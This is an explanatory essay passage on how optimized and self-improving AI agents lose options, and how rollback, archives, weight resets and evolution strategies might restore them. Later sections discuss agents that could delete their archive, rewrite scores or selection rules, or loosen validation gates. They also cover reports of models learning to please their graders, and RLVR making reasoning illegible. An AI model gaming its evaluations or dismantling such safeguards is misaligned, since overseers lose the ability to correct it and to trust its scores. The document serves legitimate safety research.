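In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the design so that agents could also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. They tested it on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives median scores on unseen test tasks, with 95% intervals.

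| Task | First agent | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting paper decisions | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Designing robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The differences are statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. The first agent scored zero on the paper task because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Part of the archive's advantage on that task may come from a better chance of finding and keeping an edit that fixed the format. As in the earlier experiment, the version without an archive replaced its current agent after every edit, whether or not the score improved.

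The agents also built records that helped them notice a kind of narrowing. In one run, the agent came to accept 99% of papers, and its accuracy was 49%. Code added in earlier edits flagged the imbalance, and after a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. Another agent kept notes comparing its versions. It described version 55 as accurate but too harsh, 64 as the best balanced and 66 as far too lenient, and used the notes to plan its next change.

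These cases count against the argument that a narrowed agent would not notice it had lost options. But the agents could see how they were doing because the experiment kept scoring them against real conference decisions. An agent that scored itself might have recorded steady success.

### What the agents could not change

In both experiments, agents change their instructions, tools and code, but every version calls a language model with the same frozen weights. Reinforcement learning narrows a model by changing its weights, so that narrowing never arises here, and restoring an old agent means restoring only its program. The frozen model also serves as an anchor that someone other than the agent supplied, since all its solutions remain available however badly the agent edits its own code.

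A system that trained its own weights would have to store old copies of them along with its old code. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes and 80 copies take about 1.1 terabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle for models of that size. Researchers would still need to test whether branching from old weights restores lost solutions as effectively as branching from old code restores lost tools. Zhang and colleagues leave agents that retrain their own models to future work.

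The agents also could not change the archive in the main experiments. A fixed outer program stored the versions, picked the parents and ran the tests. The results therefore apply to a system whose designers provide a protected archive, and they are weaker evidence about one that has to maintain and protect its own.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Rollback is a simpler use of saved copies, and it does restore the weights. The system saves a checkpoint from time to time. When learning appears to have stalled, it loads an earlier checkpoint and continues learning in a different way.

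Tai, Zhang and colleagues used rollback while training a 9-billion-parameter model to do research using web searches and images (*Long-MDR*, 2026). A single attempt could involve 75 rounds of tool use. Partway through training, the entropy of the model's tokens dropped sharply and its reward stopped rising. The model kept repeating a small set of research strategies, and an early choice of what to investigate could determine everything that followed.

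A fall in entropy alone does not trigger the rollback, since a model that is learning should become more certain. Let H̄ be average entropy and ā the average score for correct answers, each taken over the last w updates. At update u, the system looks for

H̄(u−w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u−w)| ≤ δ_a,

where δ_H and δ_a are thresholds. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the system restores the weights and the optimizer's internal state from before the collapse. It then resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

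In this run, the system went back to its checkpoint from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the model did better on validation questions than the original continuation had. The restored checkpoint still had the strategies the collapsed model had lost, so the system did not have to find them again.

The evidence comes from a single training run, which continued for only five steps after the rollback. Tai and colleagues also changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus when they rolled back the weights, so it is unclear how much the old weights contributed. Scores also depend heavily on how much tool use a test allows. On one browsing benchmark, the trained model scored 42.3% with up to 75 rounds and 35.7% with up to 50. The improvement after the rollback may therefore be partly due to the 75-round limit in the final validation test.

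The training also relied on a larger outside model, which judged the answers throughout and served as a teacher for the first five steps.

A system could calculate this trigger for itself, but the trigger would miss some declines. In the R-Zero self-training experiment, for example, entropy did not predict the fall in accuracy. The trigger also relies on the score, so if a system kept scoring its own answers higher as they got worse, the score would never level off and the rollback would never start.

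Rollback also discards whatever the system has learned since the checkpoint, and the checkpoint has to be old enough. Narrowing often begins early in training, so a copy from just before a late collapse may already lack many options. A system with limited storage could keep copies that are roughly one, two, four, eight and so on updates old. About 20 copies would reach back a million updates.

### Resetting weights without an old copy

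A system without a suitable checkpoint can still change its current weights to make itself better at learning. Neural networks trained for a long time on one dataset often become worse at learning from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. Since at least 2020, researchers have countered it by resetting some or all of a network's weights, including in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, where networks learn to play video games or control simulated robots.

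The difficulty is choosing how much to reset. Too small a reset does little for learning, and too large a reset erases useful knowledge. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, treat this as a problem with an exact solution. For each weight matrix W, they look for the closest matrix W̃ whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

minimize ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I.

A weight matrix W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The solution, W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), keeps the directions and makes all the stretches equal, so if training has left one direction with a factor of 10 and another with 0.1, both become 1. Han and colleagues prove that weights of this kind limit several known signs of lost plasticity, including neurons that rarely respond. The calculation uses only the current weights and adds less than 1% to training time.

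In tests on three Atari games and three tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, each with one reset halfway through training, FIRE matched or beat the other kinds of reset. On the Atari games, even a full reset, which replaces all the weights with new random ones, worked well. It beat a milder reset that shrinks the weights and adds noise, and it clearly trailed FIRE only on Asterix.

A full reset can work in these games because the learning algorithm keeps a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. The reset erases the network's weights but leaves the buffer, which in effect serves as the agent's own reference data when the new network relearns.

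The result was different for language. Han and colleagues trained a language model of 0.1 billion parameters on one collection of text, then continued on a larger mixture. After a full reset, the model did worse than one they had left alone, even though that one had lost plasticity. Erasing what the model knew hurt it more than the fresh start helped. FIRE did better than both. The model was tiny by current standards, and the experiment assumed continued access to the old text.

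None of these tests measured whether a lost solution came back. After a reset, a network may be able to learn a forgotten method quickly, but it doesn't have the method until something supplies examples or rewards the method when it appears. Liu and colleagues' neuron resets could bring back some old content because they copied values from a base model. FIRE has no such values to copy. It could strengthen a direction that training had suppressed, but it does the same for every weak direction, useful or not.

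A full reset is the extreme case. An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability. This rules nothing out, but it leaves the model with little more than blind search, which can reach almost nothing.

### Why reopening everything is no cure

Keeping every possibility open also undermines learning from evidence. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a limit on how far a self-modifying learner can widen its set of hypotheses before it loses any general guarantee that it will learn.

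A hypothesis class is the set of prediction rules a learner can choose from. One measure of its capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which the class contains a rule to match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including noise.

This guarantee is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class of rules has it if, for any error margin ε and any failure probability δ, some fixed number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose true error is within ε of the best in the class. The same number must be enough whatever process generates the examples.

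A self-modifying agent can also change the class itself. Let G contain every rule in every class that the agent could reach by its own way of choosing edits. The theorem states that the agent keeps the guarantee if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

If K is finite, a rule's error on m training examples differs from its true error by at most about

√((K + log(1/δ))/m),

for all the rules in G at once. More data therefore make the measured errors reliable. If the capacity of G has no limit, then for any number of examples there is a larger set on which G can fit every pattern of labels. The examples that the agent has seen then tell it nothing about the labels of the others.

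In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 points. If those labels came from coin flips, it still predicts new ones no better than chance. Each degree gives a class of polynomials with finite capacity, but if nothing caps the degree, the combined capacity of these classes is unlimited.

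To prevent this, they propose a rule with two gates. An agent accepts an edit only if the new class lies inside a family whose capacity is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples. The designers have to fix this family before anyone looks at the validation data. The edit must also lower the error on those data enough:

new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε_V + τ).

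ε_V is the most by which a measured error is likely to be wrong. It is doubled because the two errors could be wrong in opposite directions. A drop this large means the true error has fallen by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30, the best possible error in the family is 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most ten edits.

However, the rule rejects many good edits. Ignoring constants, a family with a capacity of 100 and a validation set of 10,000 examples gives an ε_V of about 0.10 at 95% confidence, so an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. The typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine, tested on about 60 tasks, would clearly fail this test, as would the two edits that lowered the score on the way to the best agent.

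A system could avoid part of this conflict by storing versions that fail the validation gate without using them. Stored versions add little capacity. A set of N fixed rules can produce at most N patterns of labels, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ N, which limits it to 6 for an archive of 80 versions and 19 for an archive of a million. The number of rules grows if the agent can keep training or editing each version, but the theorem is a reason to avoid making everything reachable at once, not a reason to avoid keeping old options.

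The theorem does not protect an agent from being too narrow, either, because its guarantee compares the agent with the best rule in the class it ends up with. An agent whose class contains only poor rules can still satisfy the guarantee, just as an agent with a dogmatic prior can correctly predict the results of its own bad policy.

The proof also assumes independent examples from a process that doesn't change. An agent that chooses its own actions and writes its own training data breaks that assumption. Without a limit on capacity, an agent has no worst-case guarantee, but it may still learn. Large neural networks often learn well even where bounds of this kind give no guarantee, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

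### When the agent controls its own archive

A system can use its own archive as an anchor. A version saved before the narrowing does not come from the narrowed policy, and its contents are the same whether the system or a laboratory saved it. As with a checkpoint, though, its age limits what it can restore.

An old version may also work poorly with what the system has built since. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run, the first agent made every edit and stayed the same while the code it edited changed. The share of its attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second.

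Who controls the archive matters more, because a narrowed agent may assign little value to its old options and delete them to free storage. An agent that merely stops using an old version can return to it later, but not if it deletes the only copy. Even a small chance of deletion adds up over many updates. If each update has a 0.1% chance of erasing the archive, the archive has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 updates and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

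An agent could also make an archive useless without deleting anything. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version's chance of selection depends on its recorded score, so an agent that could rewrite the scores or the selection formula could ensure that the system almost never went back to an old version.

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this in a further *Hyperagents* experiment. The newest agent chose which versions to branch from, and agents could rewrite the rule for choosing. In all five runs, they soon replaced the initial random choice with rules that favoured high scores but gave a bonus to versions with few offspring. Some later rules increased exploration when progress slowed.

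The average score over the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the designers' rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the agents controlled selection, they kept old versions in use. But their language model was still frozen and the tests were still fixed. The outer program also stored every working version, so the experiment does not show whether agents would preserve an archive they could erase.

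The two-gate rule has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only if the gates stay in place, and that an agent seeking a higher score may have a reason to loosen them. A second rule guarding the first would need guarding too. They don't claim to have solved the problem, but they suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the capacity limit.

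Designers could similarly protect an archive by letting the agent add versions but not alter or remove them, and by preventing it from changing the selection rule or the tests. Zhang and colleagues mention a related idea, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. With such protection, a system could reopen old options without anyone stepping in, but only because its designers had prevented it from changing one part of itself.

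## How far the language-model results carry over to other optimized agents

In nearly every recovery so far, the language model had learned from a vast amount of text before it was narrowed. An agent that learns only from reward never has that breadth, and developers now give their strongest language models far more reinforcement learning than most of the studied models received. Both differences make the recoveries weaker evidence that optimized agents in general can regain options. The studied models' losses may also be atypical, because the amount of narrowing varies greatly with the training method and the data.

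### Where the breadth comes from

Most of the recoveries involved models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and some followed only a few hundred training steps. Commercial training now differs greatly from these experiments. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. In that estimate, the share for pretraining falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%.

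These shares probably exaggerate how much more the training changes a model, because much of the computing goes into producing and grading attempts. Lambert reports that in one production run at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science. A laboratory that switches to longer tasks can use many times more computing without making more updates to the model. Still, nobody has shown that the repairs that worked on small models also work after training on this scale.

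An agent trained from scratch differs more fundamentally. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) studies agents that learn to play Atari games and control simulated robots with PPO. These agents generate their training data through their own changing behaviour, and the resulting loss of plasticity can make their performance collapse. Supplying the first step of an old solution would not help an agent in that state.

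Nor would its starting point make a useful anchor. Suppose the untrained policy π0 gives each of n outputs the same probability. Then

KL(π‖π0) = log n − H(π),

so a penalty for leaving the starting point is just an entropy bonus, which in theory keeps equally good options in use. But the untrained policy contains no information about which outputs are good, so it cannot help the agent find a lost one. The agent's only informative anchors are checkpoints from later in its own training, and those contain only what the reward had taught it by then.

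Researchers could test how much the starting breadth matters by narrowing models with different amounts of pretraining and counting how many lost solutions each one regains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar design to examine how the amount of pretraining changes the later gains from reinforcement learning in chess, where a program can check every move.

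### When the base model lacks the skill

The starting point also matters when training has to teach something the base model cannot do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) links this case to a change in the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before answering. After RLVR, this text sometimes becomes ungrammatical or impossible for people to follow.

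They define language drift by comparing the model π with P, the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for the same prompts x:

LD(π) = E_x[KL(P(·|x)‖π(·|x))].

This measure grows when the model makes ordinary human reasoning improbable, so it treats such reasoning as an option the model can lose.

Drift provably has no upper limit under RLVR. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can keep its success rate however much its reasoning changes. Under supervised imitation, drift has a finite limit because the model must keep giving some probability to the worked examples.

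The proofs assume that vocabularies and text lengths are finite, and that the human distribution, the imitation data and every model give every possible text nonzero probability. Their definition of RLVR includes any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, whether or not a real learning algorithm would produce it. The result about RLVR therefore shows that reward alone does not prevent drift. Sullivan and Koller say that it does not show that RLVR causes drift, and that an imitation run could drift further than an RLVR run in practice.

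The limit on imitation can in fact be enormous. Let M be the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the imitation data. The definitions imply that

LD(π) ≤ M × (the starting model's average loss on the data).

If people write some text a million times as often as it appears in the data, M is at least a million.

They also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach. This is less alarming than it sounds, because drift can grow while a model's reasoning stays readable. Suppose people solve a problem half the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do when they succeed. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 1.6 nats. At 99.9999% it is 6.2 nats, and at 100% it is infinite. Anyone could still read the model's reasoning, because it differs from people's only in avoiding their mistakes. The theorem is more worrying for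 problems that people almost never solve. To solve them, a model that kept writing typical human reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments, so its words would no longer mean what they used to.

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using either RLVR or imitation of worked solutions. To measure legibility, they showed other models part of the reasoning without the question and had them guess the answer it was leading to. The last column of the table gives the area between the two legibility curves. A negative number means the RLVR-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow.

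| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After imitation | Legibility, RLVR minus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterward. It mainly had to learn to stop writing once it had answered, and its reasoning stayed readable. Llama and Gemma had to learn most of the skill, and their reasoning became harder to read. Comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy hardly changed the result.

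Three models are too few to establish the cause, since Qwen may differ from the others in some other way. The imitation runs also had readable solutions to copy. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) use a more controlled setting. They know everything the model saw in pretraining and can check every step it writes, so they can tell a new procedure from an old one that has become more common.

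If the pattern holds, the base model is a poor anchor for skills it never had. Pulling a trained model back towards the base model might restore older methods and readable language, but it would also work against the skills that training added. DeepSeek had a version of this problem with its model R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

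Another trained copy might not be a good substitute. When Sullivan and Koller had separately trained copies read each other's reasoning, the RLVR copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at interpreting it than the imitation copies were, apparently because each RLVR run had changed its copy in a different way.

### A learning rule that narrows less

The losses in language models may reveal as much about GRPO as about optimization. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a method that uses the same kind of reward but does not adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. An evolution strategy makes N copies of a model, adds a different random change εᵢ to each copy's weights, and scores their answers. It then moves the original weights θ towards the changes that did well:

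θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ,

where zᵢ is a copy's score relative to the others and α sets the size of the step.

Ba and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO and with evolution strategies, giving both methods the same amount of computing. After GRPO, pass@16 and pass@32 were both below the starting model's in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, and did so again when the team trained a small reasoning model on harder mathematics. However, they raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) less than GRPO did.

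Part of the explanation is that different copies cover more problems together than one model does by trying repeatedly. If copy i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, then

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N.

If one copy succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of them will succeed in 91% of cases, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time.

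However, training ends with a single updated model, so this advantage has to carry over to it. The paper's theorem guarantees a higher pass@K only if the copies, weighted by reward, lead the old model by more than K√(ε/2), where ε measures how far the updated model's success rates depart from the copies'. At K = 32, even an ε of 0.0001 requires a lead of about 23 percentage points, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

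Ba and colleagues also used GRPO for the first half of a run and evolution strategies for the second. They report that this sequence combined GRPO's strength on pass@1 with evolution strategies' gains on pass@K. If GRPO had narrowed the model by the halfway point, evolution strategies widened it again without old weights, saved answers or a teacher. But the model may have narrowed less because it received only half the usual amount of GRPO, and pass@K does not show which solutions came back.

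### How the training data affect variety

Reinforcement learning is often the last of several training stages, and earlier stages can remove more of the variety in a model's outputs than it does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced these losses through OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt from 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

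The Think models first imitated about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the resulting checkpoint and imitated examples from a wider range of sources. Both then learned from pairs of better and worse answers before reinforcement learning, whereas RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety. For Instruct, the first figure covers both rounds of imitation.

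| Pipeline | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning had a small effect on variety on average, and slightly increased it in the Think models. But some losses were large: on GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

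Some of the variety that RL-Zero kept came from mistakes. Its models answered 49–61% of the GSM8K problems correctly on one attempt, while the final Think model answered 93%. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only correct outputs. 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following exact instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems, so much of the apparent narrowing on those problems was the removal of errors.

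The Instruct pipeline also recovered some variety without using older weights. Its starting checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and training on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of that loss. The examples came from other language models, so they count as an anchor, but they did not record this model's own past. A narrowed agent might therefore regain breadth from the outside world even if it had saved nothing from its own past. But the measure reflects how far apart the outputs are, so the new variety may not consist of the old options.

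Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, suggest that the loss comes from "forks in the road" in the training data, points where several continuations look equally promising and the example follows one without giving a reason. In a simple test, a model had to find a path through a graph from a start to a target. At the first branch, the training examples always took the correct turn but left out the search that would have identified it. During training, pass@1 rose, while pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. When the examples ran backwards from the target, which removed the choice, pass@k came close to 100% at every k and stayed there. RLVR produced the same contrast between forward and backward examples.

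The model had become confident at the fork whether its choice was right or wrong, which matters when the model gets repeated attempts. Suppose one model picks between two branches at random every time, and another picks the right branch 99.9% of the time on half the problems and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 64 attempts the random model almost always succeeds, while the confident one succeeds on only about 53% of the problems.

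The arrangement of the alternatives mattered as well as their number. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on mathematics solutions, half in ordinary language and half in code. Pass@k at large k eventually dropped sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but stayed nearly stable when each came with both. An archive of old answers might preserve more options if it held several solutions to each problem, not just a wide range of problems.

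A system that learns from its own successes tends to create the harmful arrangement for itself, because it reinforces the route that worked without learning whether other routes would have worked too.

The two studies disagree about whether the loss can be undone without retraining. Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage by making a model vary its first tokens, and conclude that training had suppressed the missing solutions without erasing them. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used is not enough. Their evidence comes from a different intervention, making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, which lowered accuracy and did not restore variety. They also compared only final answers, so they could not tell whether a model had reached the same answer in several ways.

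### Major discoveries by heavily trained systems

AI has disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sullivan and Koller credit such advances mainly to the growing scale of reinforcement learning. If narrowing severely limited what trained systems could find, the limit would probably appear in difficult research like this.

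Such systems still had enough variety for a major discovery, whatever variety they had lost. This is good evidence that an optimized system can do more than repeat what it already does well, but much weaker evidence that an individual model keeps its options or can regain them.

Developers can set many agents to work on one problem. If 10,000 agents each had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the decisive idea, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. If every agent made the same mistake, the other 9,999 would add nothing. Different instructions, tools or intermediate results can supply variety that the model lacks, and a proof checker can pick out one sound argument from many failures.

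Developers also build breadth into the models themselves. Lambert describes a common 2026 recipe: train several specialist models, then train a single student model to learn from all of them. If the student succeeds, that does not show what reinforcement learning would leave in a model without such teachers. A proof also needs only one successful route, so finding one does not show how many others the training removed.

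### Changes in dispositions

pass@k cannot detect whether training has made a model less inclined to admit uncertainty, ask for help or reconsider a plan. The older worry about optimized agents covers such dispositions as well as skills.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. The method is mainly meant to explain why undesirable traits spread, but researchers could also use it to find out why useful ones disappear.

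A simple case of training on successful attempts shows how a trait can become rare without any penalty of its own. Suppose a model shows the trait in a share p of its attempts. If attempts with the trait succeed at rate s₁, those without it at rate s₀, and all attempts together at rate s̄, then keeping only the successes changes p by

Δp = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)/s̄.

Suppose a model double-checks its work in 10% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 40% of the time because they often run out of space, while the others succeed 50% of the time. One round of training reduces double-checking to 8.2% of attempts, and ten rounds reduce it to 1.2% if the success rates stay the same. If the space limit then changed so that the two success rates swapped, ten more rounds would bring double-checking back to 10%, provided the model still did it often enough to appear among the samples.

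Trait Selection Decomposition could help test such predictions in real models. Researchers could record how often a disposition appears during training, identify the pressure that made it rarer, remove that pressure and see whether the disposition returns. If the disposition did not return, the training would have changed more than the current incentive. Repeating the test with and without old weights would show whether dispositions need an anchor, as some skills seem to.

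Dispositions may behave differently from individual solutions, because a disposition can affect every task, whereas a solution earns reward only on its own problem. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, traits that start out common get further ahead, much as popular options do in a bandit. But in the mathematical toy model described in *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reasoning aimed at getting reward comes to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor. If real training works this way, a diverse set of tasks could revive a rare disposition that was useful on most of them, but it could also spread a harmful one.

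Evidence from actual training is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model came to care more about pleasing whatever graded it as RLVR went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents trained on a sequence of tasks, comparing more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that the most noticeable features of the tasks strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued in those environments. An agent's dispositions may therefore depend on details of its training history that cannot be inferred from its reward.

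A disposition can also fade from a model's behaviour faster than from its internal activity. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, each trained on numbers written by the one before. The share of responses that expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. A probe for the trait in the model's internal activity still read about 0.58, on a scale set by the original teacher, and was positive for every prompt. A test that counted only visible behaviour would therefore have overstated how much of the trait had gone. These models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning may act differently.
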